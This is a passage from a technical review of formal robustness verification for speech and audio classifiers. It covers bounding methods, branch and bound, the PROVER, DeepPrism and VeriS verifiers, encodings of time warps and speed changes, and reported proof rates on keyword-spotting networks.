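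A different line under b improves the bound again. Any line λ·(x + 0.5) with λ between 0 and 1 stays below b. With λ = 0.5 the x terms cancel, which leaves m ≥ −0.15 for every x, the best bound any λ gives here. In a deep network, a verifier repeats the substitution backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. This takes more computation than using intervals but gives tighter bounds.

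### Branch and bound

Even with the best of these lines, the lower bound on m is only −0.15, so the verifier has to consider two cases. If x is at least 0, then a = x and b = x + 0.5 exactly, so m = 0.6. If x is below 0, then a = 0 and b is at least 0, so m ≥ 0.1. Since m is positive in both cases, the label "stop" is proved for the whole range.

Most current verifiers automate this with a method called branch and bound, which *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes along these lines:

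1. The verifier calculates a lower bound for m over the whole set. If the bound is above zero, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise it looks for an input with m below zero. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise it splits the set in two and repeats both steps for each part, until it has found a counterexample or proved every part.

In the example, splitting the neuron a at the point where it switches from zero to positive is the same as splitting the input range at x = 0. With many inputs, splitting a neuron differs from splitting the input ranges. Halving the range of each of 16,000 samples would create 2^16,000 boxes, a number with more than 4,800 digits. Splitting a neuron adds a single condition that involves all the samples it depends on, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* reports that this is far more efficient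 when there are many inputs. The number of cases can still double with every neuron split, so it matters a great deal which neurons are split.

*When to Trust AI* (2023) lists verifiers that split inputs, such as ReluVal, and verifiers that split neurons, such as Reluplex. ReluVal uses the network's gradients to choose which input to split next. Reluplex gives priority to the neurons whose ReLU condition its trial solutions violate most often. Splitting inputs is still attractive for a network with few inputs.

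*Fast and Complete* points out that a verifier that splits every neuron is complete only if it also recognises cases that no input can produce. In the example, a is positive only if x is above 0, and b is zero only if x is at most −0.5, so no input makes a positive and b zero. A verifier that did not detect this would calculate m = 0 − x + 0.1 over the whole range, get −0.9 again, and have no neuron left to split.

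α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs mostly on graphics processors. (The α in its name is unrelated to the speed factor.) It improves its lines by gradient ascent, a step-by-step search that would arrive at λ = 0.5 in the example, and it uses the conditions from earlier splits when it calculates new bounds. It also handles recurrent networks and curved functions such as sigmoid and tanh. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came fourth of thirteen tools. It uses a technique from programs that solve logic problems, recording the combinations of neuron states it has ruled out so that it does not have to examine them again.

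### PROVER: from the waveform to the label

A proof about noise on the waveform has to track how that noise affects every step that produces the log-mel spectrogram, and then the network itself. Ryou, Chen and colleagues did this in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) with a verifier called PROVER, which they present as the first to handle realistic speech classifiers built on recurrent networks. Later work still uses PROVER's treatment of the signal processing.

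PROVER cuts the recording into frames and arranges the processing in four steps:

1. It multiplies each frame by a matrix that combines a filter for emphasising rapid changes, the window and the Fourier transform, with the real and imaginary parts kept separate.
2. It squares every resulting number.
3. It multiplies by a second matrix, which adds up the squares within each mel band.
4. It takes the logarithm of each band's energy.

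The two multiplications lose no precision, because they turn linear expressions in the samples into other linear expressions. The square and the logarithm are curves, so PROVER encloses each between two straight lines.

For the square of a number x between l and u, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line touches the curve in the middle:

(u + l)·x − ((u + l)/2)² ≤ x² ≤ (u + l)·x − u·l.

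If x lies between 1 and 3, the linear bounds are 4x − 4 ≤ x² ≤ 4x − 3. These lines are only 1 apart, whereas interval bounds would only place x² between 1 and 9. In general, for x between l and u, the gap between the lines is ((u − l)/2)², so halving the range of x reduces the gap to a quarter.

If l is positive and u is more than three times as large, the lower line drops below zero at its left end, even though a square is never negative. This can cause trouble in the next steps because negative numbers have no logarithm. In that case, PROVER uses a flatter line that still touches the curve but equals 0.00001 at its left end. If x could be zero, the lower bound is zero.

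The logarithm bends the other way, so the line joining its ends is the lower bound. The upper bound is the tangent at the midpoint of the range. Ryou and colleagues describe this line as parallel to the lower one, but their formula gives the tangent. The formula is correct, because a parallel line through the same point would cross the curve.

Quiet bands are the hardest to bound because the logarithm magnifies small differences near silence. Noise that raises a band's energy from 0.01 to 1.01 increases its logarithm by 4.6.

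When Ryou and colleagues bounded the square and the logarithm with intervals instead of straight lines, the share of spoken digits for which PROVER found a proof fell from 86 to 61 percent at one noise level and from 70 to 20 percent at a higher one.

### Bounding a network with memory

The classifiers that PROVER handles contain LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which read the frames one after another and carry a memory from each frame to the next. At frame t the memory c and the output h are

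c_t = σ(f)·c_(t−1) + σ(i)·tanh(g) and h_t = σ(o)·tanh(c_t).

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to one between −1 and 1. The values f, i, g and o are weighted sums of the current frame and the previous output. σ(f) sets how much of the old memory remains, σ(i) how much new information is added, and σ(o) how much of the memory appears in the output.

Products such as σ(x)·tanh(y) depend on two uncertain numbers. Their values form a curved surface over a rectangle, and a verifier needs one plane below this surface and one above it. To find the lower plane, PROVER first picks 100 random points in the rectangle and calculates the plane that comes closest to the surface while staying below it at those points. This plane might still cut through the surface elsewhere. PROVER therefore calculates exactly how far the surface dips below the plane, which is possible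 because the derivatives of σ and tanh have a simple form, and lowers the plane by that amount. This correction makes the bound valid whichever random points were picked, though the points affect how tight it is.

The plane closest to each surface does not always give the best final result, just as the best λ in the small example depended on the other neuron. A refined version of PROVER therefore calculates five candidate planes for each product, one from the whole rectangle and four from the triangles between its diagonals. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so PROVER can freely adjust the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the correct label's lead. It has to do this separately for each wrong label.

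### How quiet the proved noise is

Ryou and colleagues measure noise relative to the loudest sample of the recording. If that sample has size p and the noise on each sample is at most ε, the noise level is 20·log10(ε/p) decibels.

At −90 dB, ε is about p/31,600. The samples of a 16-bit recording are whole numbers up to 32,767, so even in the loudest recording this noise changes a sample by about one unit. At −100 dB, ε is at most a third of a unit, which is less than the rounding error from storing the sound in 16 bits. Most people would consider a recording fairly clean if its background noise were 50 dB below the speech, but that noise has a hundred times the amplitude of noise at −90 dB.

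The first test used spoken digits recorded at 8,000 Hz. The network has a layer of 40 ReLU neurons followed by two LSTM layers of 32 units each, with about 18,000 weights in total. It receives ten mel bands per frame and about 15 frames per recording, and classifies 83.6 percent of the recordings correctly. Ryou and colleagues ran PROVER on the first 100 correctly classified recordings. With single planes, it proved robustness for 86 percent at −90 dB and for 70 percent at −80 dB. At −70 dB, the refined version proved robustness for twice as many recordings as the single-plane version.

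The second test used Speech Commands, which contains one-word recordings with 35 labels. The network is larger, with 50 ReLU neurons and two LSTM layers of 50 units, or about 43,000 weights, and classifies 80 percent of recordings correctly. The refined PROVER proved robustness for 75 percent of the correctly classified recordings at −110 dB and for 46 percent at −100 dB. If the tested recordings are typical, the network is correct and provably robust at −100 dB for about 37 percent of all recordings.

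The true share of robust recordings could be much higher than the share PROVER proves robust. PROVER searches only for proofs, and a failed proof may result from either a real weakness of the classifier or a loose bound. Searching for counterexamples on the same recordings would help distinguish these cases, but Ryou and colleagues do not report such a search.

### Noise on features instead of samples

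Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, add the noise later, to the features that the network receives. They describe the possible inputs as a star set, which contains all points of the form

c + k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₙvₙ,

where c is a centre, each v is a direction, and the numbers k satisfy a list of linear conditions. A layer's weights move the centre and the directions and leave the conditions as they are, so a star set passes through a weighted sum exactly.

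One of their networks distinguishes half-second clips of white, pink and brown noise using two features per time step, which describe the centre and slope of the mel spectrum. The other two assign recordings of Japanese vowels to nine classes using twelve features per time step. Pal and Johnson do not state how many LSTM units the networks have. The table gives the share of recordings they report as robust when every feature at every time step can change by 50 or 90 percent of its mean value.

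| Network | Accuracy | Robust at 50% | Robust at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise types, LSTM | 100% | 80.3% | 8.3% |
| Vowels, LSTM | 93.5% | 74.9% | 8.4% |
| Vowels, convolution and LSTM | 96.5% | 65.9% | 0% |

Changes of 50 percent in the features are not comparable with PROVER's noise levels, though they seem much larger, because nobody has worked out which changes to the waveform would produce them. Some combinations of feature changes may not correspond to any sound.

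There is also reason to doubt that these figures are proofs. Noise on all features includes the case of noise on only one, so the share of robust recordings should be no higher when all features can change. Yet for the LSTM on vowels, it is 74.9 percent with noise on all features and 68.2 percent with noise on one. The discrepancy is even larger for the other vowel network. An exact calculation could not give this result unless the size of the noise differed between the two tests.

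The rule for multiplying star sets may be the cause. For example, two quantities between 1 and 3 can be written as 2 + k and 2 + k′, with k and k′ between −1 and 1. Their product is 4 + 2k + 2k′ + kk′, which is not linear and ranges from 1 to 9. The rule in the paper multiplies the centres but keeps the original directions, so even if both directions are added, it covers only the range from 2 to 6. A proof based on a set that leaves out possible values is not sound. The software may treat products differently from the paper, but unless someone checks the code, the percentages are hard to rely on.

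### Tighter planes for recurrent networks

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, return to noise on the waveform and improve on PROVER's planes. Their verifier, DeepPrism, looks for an upper and a lower plane that enclose a small volume and tilt little. PROVER already approximately minimises the volume by minimising the total gap at its random points, so the main novelty is the limit on tilt. DeepPrism can also divide the rectangle into up to sixteen parts, calculate planes for each part and combine them with adjustable weights, much as PROVER does with its triangles.

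| Recordings and noise level | Largest noise relative to the peak | PROVER, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes | DeepPrism, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, −90 dB | 1/31,600 | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Digits, −80 dB | 1/10,000 | 70% | 72% | 85% |
| Speech Commands, −100 dB | 1/100,000 | 44% | 46% | 67% |
| Speech Commands, −90 dB | 1/31,600 | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Speech Commands, −80 dB | 1/10,000 | 3% | 3% | 6% |

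Lin and colleagues do not give the sizes of their speech networks. Their figures for PROVER on the digits are the same as those Ryou and colleagues reported, which suggests that both groups used the same network or very similar ones.

With single planes, DeepPrism gained at most two percentage points in these tests, or two recordings if each speech test used 100 recordings, as the image tests did. It gained much more on images of handwritten digits, where the share of images with a proof rose from 45 to 83 percent in one setting. For speech, most of the improvement came from dividing the rectangle, which took about thirty times as long as using single planes on Speech Commands at −100 dB. Even with the division, the method found a proof for only 6 percent of the recordings at −80 dB, which is far quieter than ordinary background noise.

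### Kinds of noise and sizes of network

A proof from PROVER or DeepPrism covers any noise that changes no sample by more than ε, including hiss, hum and any pattern that an attacker might construct. It does not cover echo or a change of microphone, which usually alter samples by far more than these limits allow. The box of allowed noise lets each sample vary independently, so it cannot describe a speed change, which moves all the samples together.

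Both speech networks with known sizes are small. The HuBERT recogniser has 317 million weights, more than 7,000 times as many as the Speech Commands network. But Ryou and colleagues also obtained proofs for a network with four LSTM layers of 256 units, or nearly two million weights, that recognises human activities from motion sensors, so the number of weights is not the only obstacle.

The number of frames seems to matter more for precision. When Ryou and colleagues fed images to an LSTM in four slices, the refined PROVER proved robustness for 91 percent of them. With seven slices and the same noise limit, it proved robustness for only 63 percent, because the slack in the bounds accumulates from one step to the next. Ma and Yu's classifier splits a one-second clip into 98 frames, more than six times as many as the average digit recording has in these tests. Randomized smoothing avoids accumulating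 slack because it only needs to run the classifier many times, but its guarantees are statistical.

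## How can a speed change be written in a form that a verifier accepts?

In a speed change, a single number, α, determines every sample. The noise ranges that PROVER and DeepPrism use cannot express this dependence, so a verifier needs a different description of the inputs.

### Why a noise box fails

In a one-second clip of a 1,000 Hz tone with amplitude A, a speed-up of 0.05 percent (α = 1.0005), which hardly anyone would hear, moves the sound at the end of the clip by 0.5 ms. This is half a period of the tone, so a trough can land where there was a crest, and a sample can change by 2A. Halfway through the clip, the tone has moved by a quarter of a period, and a sample can still change by 1.4A.

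As α varies from 0.9995 to 1.0005, the tone near the end of the clip shifts by a full period, so each sample there takes every value from −A to A. The smallest box that contains all these clips therefore also contains clips that end in hiss or in a fragment of another word, which no speed change produces. In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe the same problem for changes of colour and brightness in images, where the smallest box causes too many false alarms.

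Smaller speed changes need smaller boxes, but even very small changes need boxes that exceed PROVER's limit for noise at −90 dB. The last samples of the tone stay within that limit only if α is within about five billionths of 1, a deviation ten thousand times smaller than the clock drift of an ordinary sound card. Covering the speeds from 1 to 1.05 would take about five million such boxes.

### Filters and time warps

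*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* presents VeriS, a program by Hai Duong and three colleagues that builds the dependence between samples into the network. It covers two kinds of change, both of which make each new sample a weighted sum of old ones.

A position-invariant change uses the same weights at every position, as a filter does. In the paper's example, the weights 1, 0 and 0.5 turn the samples 1, 2, 3, 4 into 1, 2.5, 4, 3. Each new sample is the original sample before it plus half the original sample after it, counting samples beyond the ends as zero. The paper calls this an echo, although this order of weights puts the faint copy before the loud one.

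VeriS then lets the strength of the filter vary. If x is the recording and F is the filtered recording, the input at perturbation strength z is

x + z·(F − x), with z from 0 to 1.

For a given recording, x and F − x are fixed lists of numbers. In the example, F − x is 0, 0.5, 1, −1, so z = 0.5 gives 1, 2.25, 3.5, 3.5. This formula is an ordinary network layer whose only input is z. VeriS places it before the classifier and uses a verifier to check whether the label stays the same for all z from 0 to 1.

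A position-varying change, such as a time warp, can use different weights at each position. A table P holds one row of weights for each new sample, and the weights in each row must add up to 1. Structural robustness means that the classifier gives every changed version the same label as the original, whatever the kind of change. If the original's label is wrong, a proof shows only that the changed versions get the same wrong label.

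### The encoding of a time warp

An offset vector c defines the warp. At full strength, new sample i takes the value that the old recording has at position i + c[i]. At strength z, the position is i + z·c[i], which usually lies between two old samples. VeriS gives old sample j the weight

P[i,j] = ψ(i + z·c[i] − j), where ψ(k) = max(0, 1 − |k|).

The function ψ looks like a tent. It is 1 at k = 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance of one sample on either side. If the reading position is 10.3, sample 10 gets a weight of 0.7, sample 11 gets 0.3 and all the others get nothing. This is linear interpolation, in a form that a network can compute:

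1. The first layer multiplies z by each c[i] and adds i, which gives the reading positions.
2. The next step subtracts every j from every reading position, which gives a distance k for each pair of positions.
3. Three ReLUs turn each distance into a weight.
4. The last layer multiplies each weight by the old sample x[j] and adds up the products for each i.

The weights of this network's last layer are the recording's samples, so a tester needs a new perturbation network for every recording.

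Step 3 needs three ReLUs because VeriS replaces the absolute value |k| with ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k), which gives

ψ(k) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(k) − ReLU(−k)).

Replacing the absolute value with two ReLUs is essential in practice, since without the paper's optimisations the verifiers solved no warp problems in time. According to the paper, straight lines enclose two ReLUs more tightly than one absolute value, but the best possible lines are equally tight for both. If k lies between −1 and 1, the best upper line for |k| is 1, and the upper lines for the two ReLUs, (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2, also add up to 1. The best lower lines agree too. The gain must therefore come from the software, which has good lines for ReLU but poor ones for the absolute value.

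### A worked example

The paper's example uses the recording x = [1, 2, 3, 4] and the offsets c = [0.2, −1.3, 0.4, −1.2]. Each sample equals its position number, so the interpolated value equals the reading position, which makes the result easy to check.

| New sample | Reading position | z = 0.5 | z = 1, formula | z = 1, printed matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.2z | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 − 1.3z | 1.35 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
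| 3 | 3 + 0.4z | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4 − 1.2z | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

At z = 0.5, the second new sample is read at position 1.35, so it is 0.65 times the first old sample plus 0.35 times the second. If the old samples have values 1 and 2, the new value is 0.65 + 0.7 = 1.35.

The last column comes from the matrix printed in the preprint of September 2025, which disagrees with the formula once a shift exceeds one sample. The matrix gives the second new sample as 1 + |1 − 1.3z|. This is correct until z reaches about 0.77, where the reading position arrives at the first old sample. After that, the printed value rises again, as if the reading position had turned back, whereas in the formula the position continues past that sample. The error probably affects only the illustration, because the preprint's algorithm uses the general formula and its text gives the result at z = 1 as [1.2, 0.7, 3.4,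 2.8], which agrees with the formula. The preprint reports that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both proved this example, but if they received the printed matrix, they proved it for a different warp.

### From a warp to a speed change

For a uniform speed change, the offsets have to grow in proportion to the position. If the positions start at 0 and c[i] = 0.05·i, new sample i reads at

i + z·0.05·i = (1 + 0.05z)·i,

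so α = 1 + 0.05z. As z goes from 0 to 1, α takes every value from 1 to 1.05. Offsets of −0.05·i cover the speeds from 1 down to 0.95. Since the formula also works for negative z, a tester could cover both directions in one query by letting z run from −1 to 1.

The clip's end needs no special treatment. VeriS's keyword-spotting networks take 4,000 samples, at positions 0 to 3,999. At α = 1.05, new sample 3,809 falls at old position 3,999.45, just past the last old sample, and gets 0.55 times that sample's value. New sample 3,810 falls at 4,000.5, where no old sample is close enough to contribute, so all its weights are zero. The last 190 new samples are therefore silent, as when software pads a shortened clip with zeros. At α = 0.95, the last new sample falls at 3,799.05, so the output omits the final 199 old samples, as when software crops a clip that has become too long.

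A proof for this warp therefore includes the effects of padding and cropping at every speed in the range. If the system adds zeros at both ends, the offsets should be 0.05·(i − 2,000), which keep the middle of the clip in place. Adding a constant to all the offsets delays or advances the whole clip.

### Forty-eight million neurons

The perturbation network has three ReLUs for each pair of an old and a new position. With 4,000 samples, this makes

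3 × 4,000² = 48,000,000,

which matches the 48 million neurons the paper lists for the warped keyword spotters. It also lists heart-signal classifiers with 2,714 samples, for which the same sum gives 22 million, again as in the paper. The filter versions of the keyword spotters have only about 41,000 neurons, so nearly all the neurons in the combined network do nothing but interpolate. At the usual 16,000 samples per second, a one-second clip would require 768 million.

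Most of these neurons are unnecessary for a small speed change. If α stays between 1 and 1.05, new sample 1,000 comes from somewhere between positions 1,000 and 1,050, so the other 3,950 or so old samples always have zero weight. Leaving out pairs of new and old samples whose weight is always zero reduces the number of pairs from 16 million to about 390,000, and the number of ReLUs from 48 million to about 1.2 million. Fixing the middle of the clip halves the largest shift and reduces the total further.

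Another encoding needs still fewer ReLUs. The value of each new sample is a piecewise linear function of z that bends whenever the reading position passes an old sample. A network can reproduce this function with one ReLU per bend, or about 380,000 ReLUs for the whole clip.

Leaving out pairs would save memory and time but would not tighten the bounds, because a verifier can easily show that an unreachable sample has zero weight. The bounds are loose because of the samples within reach. Near the end of the clip, the reading position sweeps across about 200 old samples. Each can have any weight from 0 to 1, but the weights always add up to 1. If a verifier bounds each weight separately, it loses this constraint. For a steady tone, the resulting bounds would be looser than the noise box and would allow the new sample to be dozens of times louder than the tone.

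Splitting the range of z into pieces solves this. If a piece is so narrow that the reading position stays between two neighbouring old samples, the weights are exact linear functions of z within it. For the last samples of the clip, each piece must be about 1/200 of the full range. Splitting this finely is practical because z is the network's only input.

### What the warp model leaves out

An offset vector can reverse the order of samples, as the wave-shaped toy warp did earlier. In the worked example, the third and fourth new samples read at the same place when z = 0.625 and in reverse order above that. The first and second swap at z ≈ 0.67. To keep the samples in order at full strength, the offset must never drop by one sample or more from one position to the next. Uniform speed changes satisfy this condition, but the designer of a wave-shaped warp has to check that it does. If the warp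 allows reversed passages, a proof is stronger than necessary, and a counterexample that contains them may be useless.

The rows of P do not always add up to 1, either. In the example at z = 1, the second new sample is read at position 0.7, before the first old sample. Only the first old sample is within reach, with a weight of 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is lost. Strictly speaking, this warp falls outside the paper's definition of a position-varying change, as does every speed-up that runs past the end of the clip. The lost weight does little harm in audio, because the effect is the same as reading silence outside the clip.

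Linear interpolation is a larger problem because it weakens high frequencies, which at a low sampling rate affects much of the speech. With 4,000 samples per second, even a 1,000 Hz tone loses up to 29 percent of its amplitude. The encoding also has no anti-aliasing filter, so at α = 1.05 anything above 1,905 Hz turns into a lower frequency.

A tester could correct much of this before the proof starts, because the recording is fixed. Good software can first compute a version with eight times as many samples per second. Interpolating between those closer samples reduces the amplitude of the 1,000 Hz tone by only about 0.5 percent. The same software can remove everything above 1,905 Hz, although at the milder speeds the clip then loses a little of the high-frequency sound it should keep. The extra samples would increase the number of bends, and therefore the size of the perturbation network,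 about eightfold.

This encoding cannot represent tempo changes, which preserve pitch, because reading a waveform faster always raises its pitch. In WSOLA, a tiny change in α can also make a cut jump to a different place. The output would then change abruptly as z increases, which a network of linear layers and ReLUs cannot reproduce exactly.

Finally, each query covers only one shape of warp, at different strengths. This is enough for uniform speed changes, where only α varies, but a proof for one pattern of hurried and dragged syllables doesn't cover any other pattern. The paper considers using several variables but says the weights might then no longer add up to 1. This is a problem if the variables control the weights directly, but if they control the offsets, ψ still produces weights that add up to 1 anywhere inside the clip. A tester could, for example, use one variable for the speed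 and one for the delay, though this would enlarge the set to search.

### Earlier encodings of image transformations

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* describes VeriS as the first framework, to its authors' knowledge, to define and verify structural robustness. The basic idea appeared earlier, in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019). Its method, Semantify-NN, places small perturbation layers before an image classifier, with the strength of the change as the only input.

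Their layer for hue, which is a colour's position on the colour wheel, uses one ReLU per bend. On a scale from 0 to 6, the share of red in a pure colour h stays at 1 until h = 1, falls to 0 at h = 2, stays there until h = 4 and climbs back to 1 at h = 5. The formula is

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

The compact encoding of a speed change, with its 380,000 bends, works in the same way. Mohapatra and colleagues report that they could verify ranges 100 to 1,000 times as large with their method as with a box around all the changed images. Dividing the range into parts improved the results by a further 100 to 300 percent.

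DeepG handles rotation, scaling and other geometric changes of images without adding a layer. It samples parameter values and then solves an optimisation problem to find straight lines that enclose each pixel's value. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses the values more tightly by using several line segments per pixel. It uses limits on how fast a pixel's value can change to ensure that the segments also hold between the sampled parameter values.

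For audio, such lines would enclose each sample's value as a function of α. They are much tighter than boxes because they follow the sample as it rises or falls, so the only slack comes from its curvature. For the last samples of the 1,000 Hz tone, keeping the slack as small as noise at −90 dB would require dividing the range from α = 1 to 1.05 into about 14,000 pieces, compared with five million for boxes. That is still a lot for a single clip, so it matters how a verifier divides the range.

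Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen address that problem with a program called VeeP. Uniform pieces waste time if they are too small, and the proof fails if they are too large. Repeated halving wastes time trying large pieces that fail. VeeP instead predicts the best size for the next piece from the steps it has already taken. It estimates how large a piece can be before the proof fails, and how much of the range the verifier proves per second. For a piece of size δ, this rate is roughly proportional to δ·e^(−βδ), with β estimated from earlier steps. This expression is largest at δ = 1/β, so VeeP uses a piece of that size unless it expects the proof to fail.

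In tests on brightness, contrast and colour with a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP proved on average at least 96 percent of the largest provable range, in 29 minutes. Splitting the range by repeated halving reached 74 percent in 54 minutes, and splitting it into uniform pieces reached 73 percent in 62 minutes. The method is not specific to images, so it could also split a range of speeds. However, it would probably have to take very small steps for sounds late in a clip, because their samples change so quickly with α.

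VeriS's claim to be first is hardest to defend for filters. *DeepCert* (2021) had already used an existing verifier to check image classifiers against blur. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio varied the strength of blurring and sharpening filters, wrote the result as a linear layer in front of the network and split the range of the strength. This is essentially VeriS's method for filters, and it appeared several months before the VeriS preprint. Brückner and Lomuscio also claimed to have the first solution for effects such as camera shake. VeriS's developers seem to have accepted the precedent. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, a later paper from the same group by Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, lists Brückner and Lomuscio's method as one that handles filters directly. With a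 single filter, its formula for this older type of perturbation is the same as VeriS's.

Changes that vary with position also had precedents. Rotating or enlarging an image requires interpolating between the original pixels at points that depend on position, and stretching an image along one axis is the visual equivalent of a speed change. For time series, *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) had used changes of timing for attacks and training, but not for proofs. The new parts of VeriS seem to be the proof about time warps of audio and heart signals and an encoding simple enough for ordinary verifiers.

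### Following the path exactly

With only one input, a verifier may not need loose bounds at all. As z goes from 0 to 1, the warped clip follows a path through the space of possible inputs, and this path consists of straight pieces. If the classifier uses only linear layers, ReLUs and maxima, its scores also change in straight pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, present an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds all the places where they bend:

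1. It starts with a straight piece of the path. Linear layers keep it straight.
2. At a ReLU layer, it calculates where each neuron's input crosses zero and cuts the piece there. If the input goes from q at one end to r at the other, the crossing lies at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way.
3. It passes the resulting pieces on to the next layer and cuts them again, until it reaches the scores.

On each final piece, the lead of the correct label over any other label is a linear function of z, so it is smallest at one of the two ends. If the correct label leads at every cut, it leads everywhere in between. As with a grid, the tester runs the classifier at a finite list of speeds, but here a correct result at all of them is a proof for the whole range, apart from rounding errors.

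Sotoudeh and Thakur compared ExactLine with sampling on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Along one line of approach, ExactLine found a stretch where the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong left" and back. Sampling points along the same line had missed it.

For VeriS's filters, the path from the original clip to the filtered one is a single straight line, which is the problem ExactLine solves. The path for a speed change can bend wherever a reading position passes an old sample. In a clip of 4,000 samples, this happens at roughly 230,000 different speeds between α = 1 and 1.05. The path is also cut wherever a neuron in the classifier changes sign. A neuron that responds to a 1,000 Hz tone in the middle of the clip would change sign about 50 times over this range. If that were typical of all 41,000 neurons, there would be about two million such cuts. A computer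 that classifies 10,000 clips per second could check them all in a few minutes.

This is a rough estimate, and the real number could be much larger. In the worst case, the number of pieces can grow as d^l, where d is the number of ReLUs per layer and l is the number of layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur found far fewer in practice, because most neurons do not change sign along the line. Their algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. But they worked with aircraft data and images, and a speed change causes far more sign changes than a straight line between two images.

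Enumeration would be even simpler if the player used the nearest old sample instead of interpolating. A new clip would then appear only when some reading position crossed the midpoint between two samples, so there would be at most about 380,000 different clips between α = 1 and 1.05. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) uses this kind of counting for image filters, whose sizes can only be whole numbers of pixels. Running the classifier on each of these clips would check the whole range of speeds without a verifier. But nearest-sample playback sounds rough, and few systems use it.

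### Adding a log-mel front end

VeriS's keyword spotters take the waveform directly, but many systems first compute a log-mel spectrogram. In principle, a verifier can include the spectrogram calculation between the perturbation network and the classifier. Mohapatra and colleagues note that a layer in front of the classifier can be arbitrarily complicated as long as each of its functions can be bounded by straight lines, and PROVER already has such bounds for the square and the logarithm. ExactLine would no longer work, because the square and the logarithm are not piecewise linear.

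In practice, step-by-step bounds are too loose because they do not account for how much of the waveform's variation the front end removes. The Fourier transform describes each frequency by two numbers, which for a steady tone of amplitude 1 behave like cos φ and sin φ, where φ is the phase. A slight speed change moves the phase of a sound late in the recording through a whole cycle. Both numbers swing between −1 and 1, but the energy, cos² φ + sin² φ, stays at 1. A verifier that bounds the two squares separately concludes only that the energy is between 0 and 2. The next step takes the logarithm, which has no lower limit near zero. To get useful bounds, the verifier would have to split the range of α into pieces so small that the phase moved by only a small part of a cycle within each.

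A better approach might be to skip the waveform and bound the spectrogram directly. For a fixed recording, each value in the spectrogram depends only on α, and 98 frames with 40 mel bands give 3,920 values. As in DeepG, a program could calculate each value at many speeds, enclose the results between straight lines and give these lines to the verifier. The program could use any resampler, including a good one. The hard part would be proving how far a value can move between two tested speeds, especially in quiet bands.

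For tempo changes, a tester could apply VeriS's warp to the frames of the spectrogram instead of the samples of the waveform. All the bands move together, so they can share one set of weights, and 98 frames need only about 29,000 ReLUs (3 × 98²). This would represent an ideal tempo change, without stretching artefacts. Where weights are missing at the end of a clip, the formula fills in zeros. Zero represents silence in a waveform, but in a log-mel spectrogram it represents an energy of 1, which may be quite loud. The tester would therefore first have to shift the scale so that zero represents silence.

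## What has been proved about audio classifiers under time warping?

The main results come from *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, a September 2025 preprint that tests VeriS. For two small keyword spotters, a verifier proved that the label stays the same in 281 of 360 problems with the weakest warps, but in only 19 of 360 with the strongest. The preprint gives warp strength only as a value of z, so the proofs do not yet translate into a range of speeds.

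### Networks, warps and time limits

The keyword spotters, M3 and M5, are convolutional networks that classify the raw waveform. VeriS's developers trained small versions, with 32 and 64 convolutional channels, on one-word recordings from Speech Commands. Each network takes 4,000 samples. If these samples still cover a whole second, they contain no frequencies above 2,000 Hz and so lack most of the hiss of the "s" in "yes" and "stop". The preprint does not report how accurate the networks are, so some of the proofs may concern wrong labels.

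For comparison, the developers trained the same two designs to distinguish four types of heart rhythm in electrocardiograms of 2,714 samples.

Each problem combines a network, a recording, a warp and a range of z. The warps have linear, sinusoidal or Gaussian offsets, and z goes up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. There are 120 keyword problems for each offset shape and range, 60 per network. The developers never tested a warp at full strength, to keep verification times reasonable.

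The tests ran on a machine with an eight-core processor and one Nvidia L4 graphics card, with a limit of 60 seconds for each warp problem. This limit is based on the rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, which allow up to six hours for a whole set of problems, or 20 seconds each for 1,080 problems.

The developers also checked that the warp layer changes nothing at z = 0 and applies the full warp at z = 1. The example matrix printed in the preprint has an error that gives the wrong result at z = 1. The second check should catch this error, so it probably did not affect these tests.

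### Proofs at three strengths

The table shows how many problems NeuralSAT, the verifier behind the main results, proved.

| Range of z | Keywords, linear | Keywords, sinusoidal | Keywords, Gaussian | All keyword problems | All heart-signal problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 112 of 120 | 80 of 120 | 89 of 120 | 281 of 360 (78%) | 240 of 288 (83%) |
| 0 to 0.2 | 41 of 120 | 16 of 120 | 23 of 120 | 80 of 360 (22%) | 203 of 288 (70%) |
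| 0 to 0.3 | 18 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 19 of 360 (5%) | 124 of 288 (43%) |

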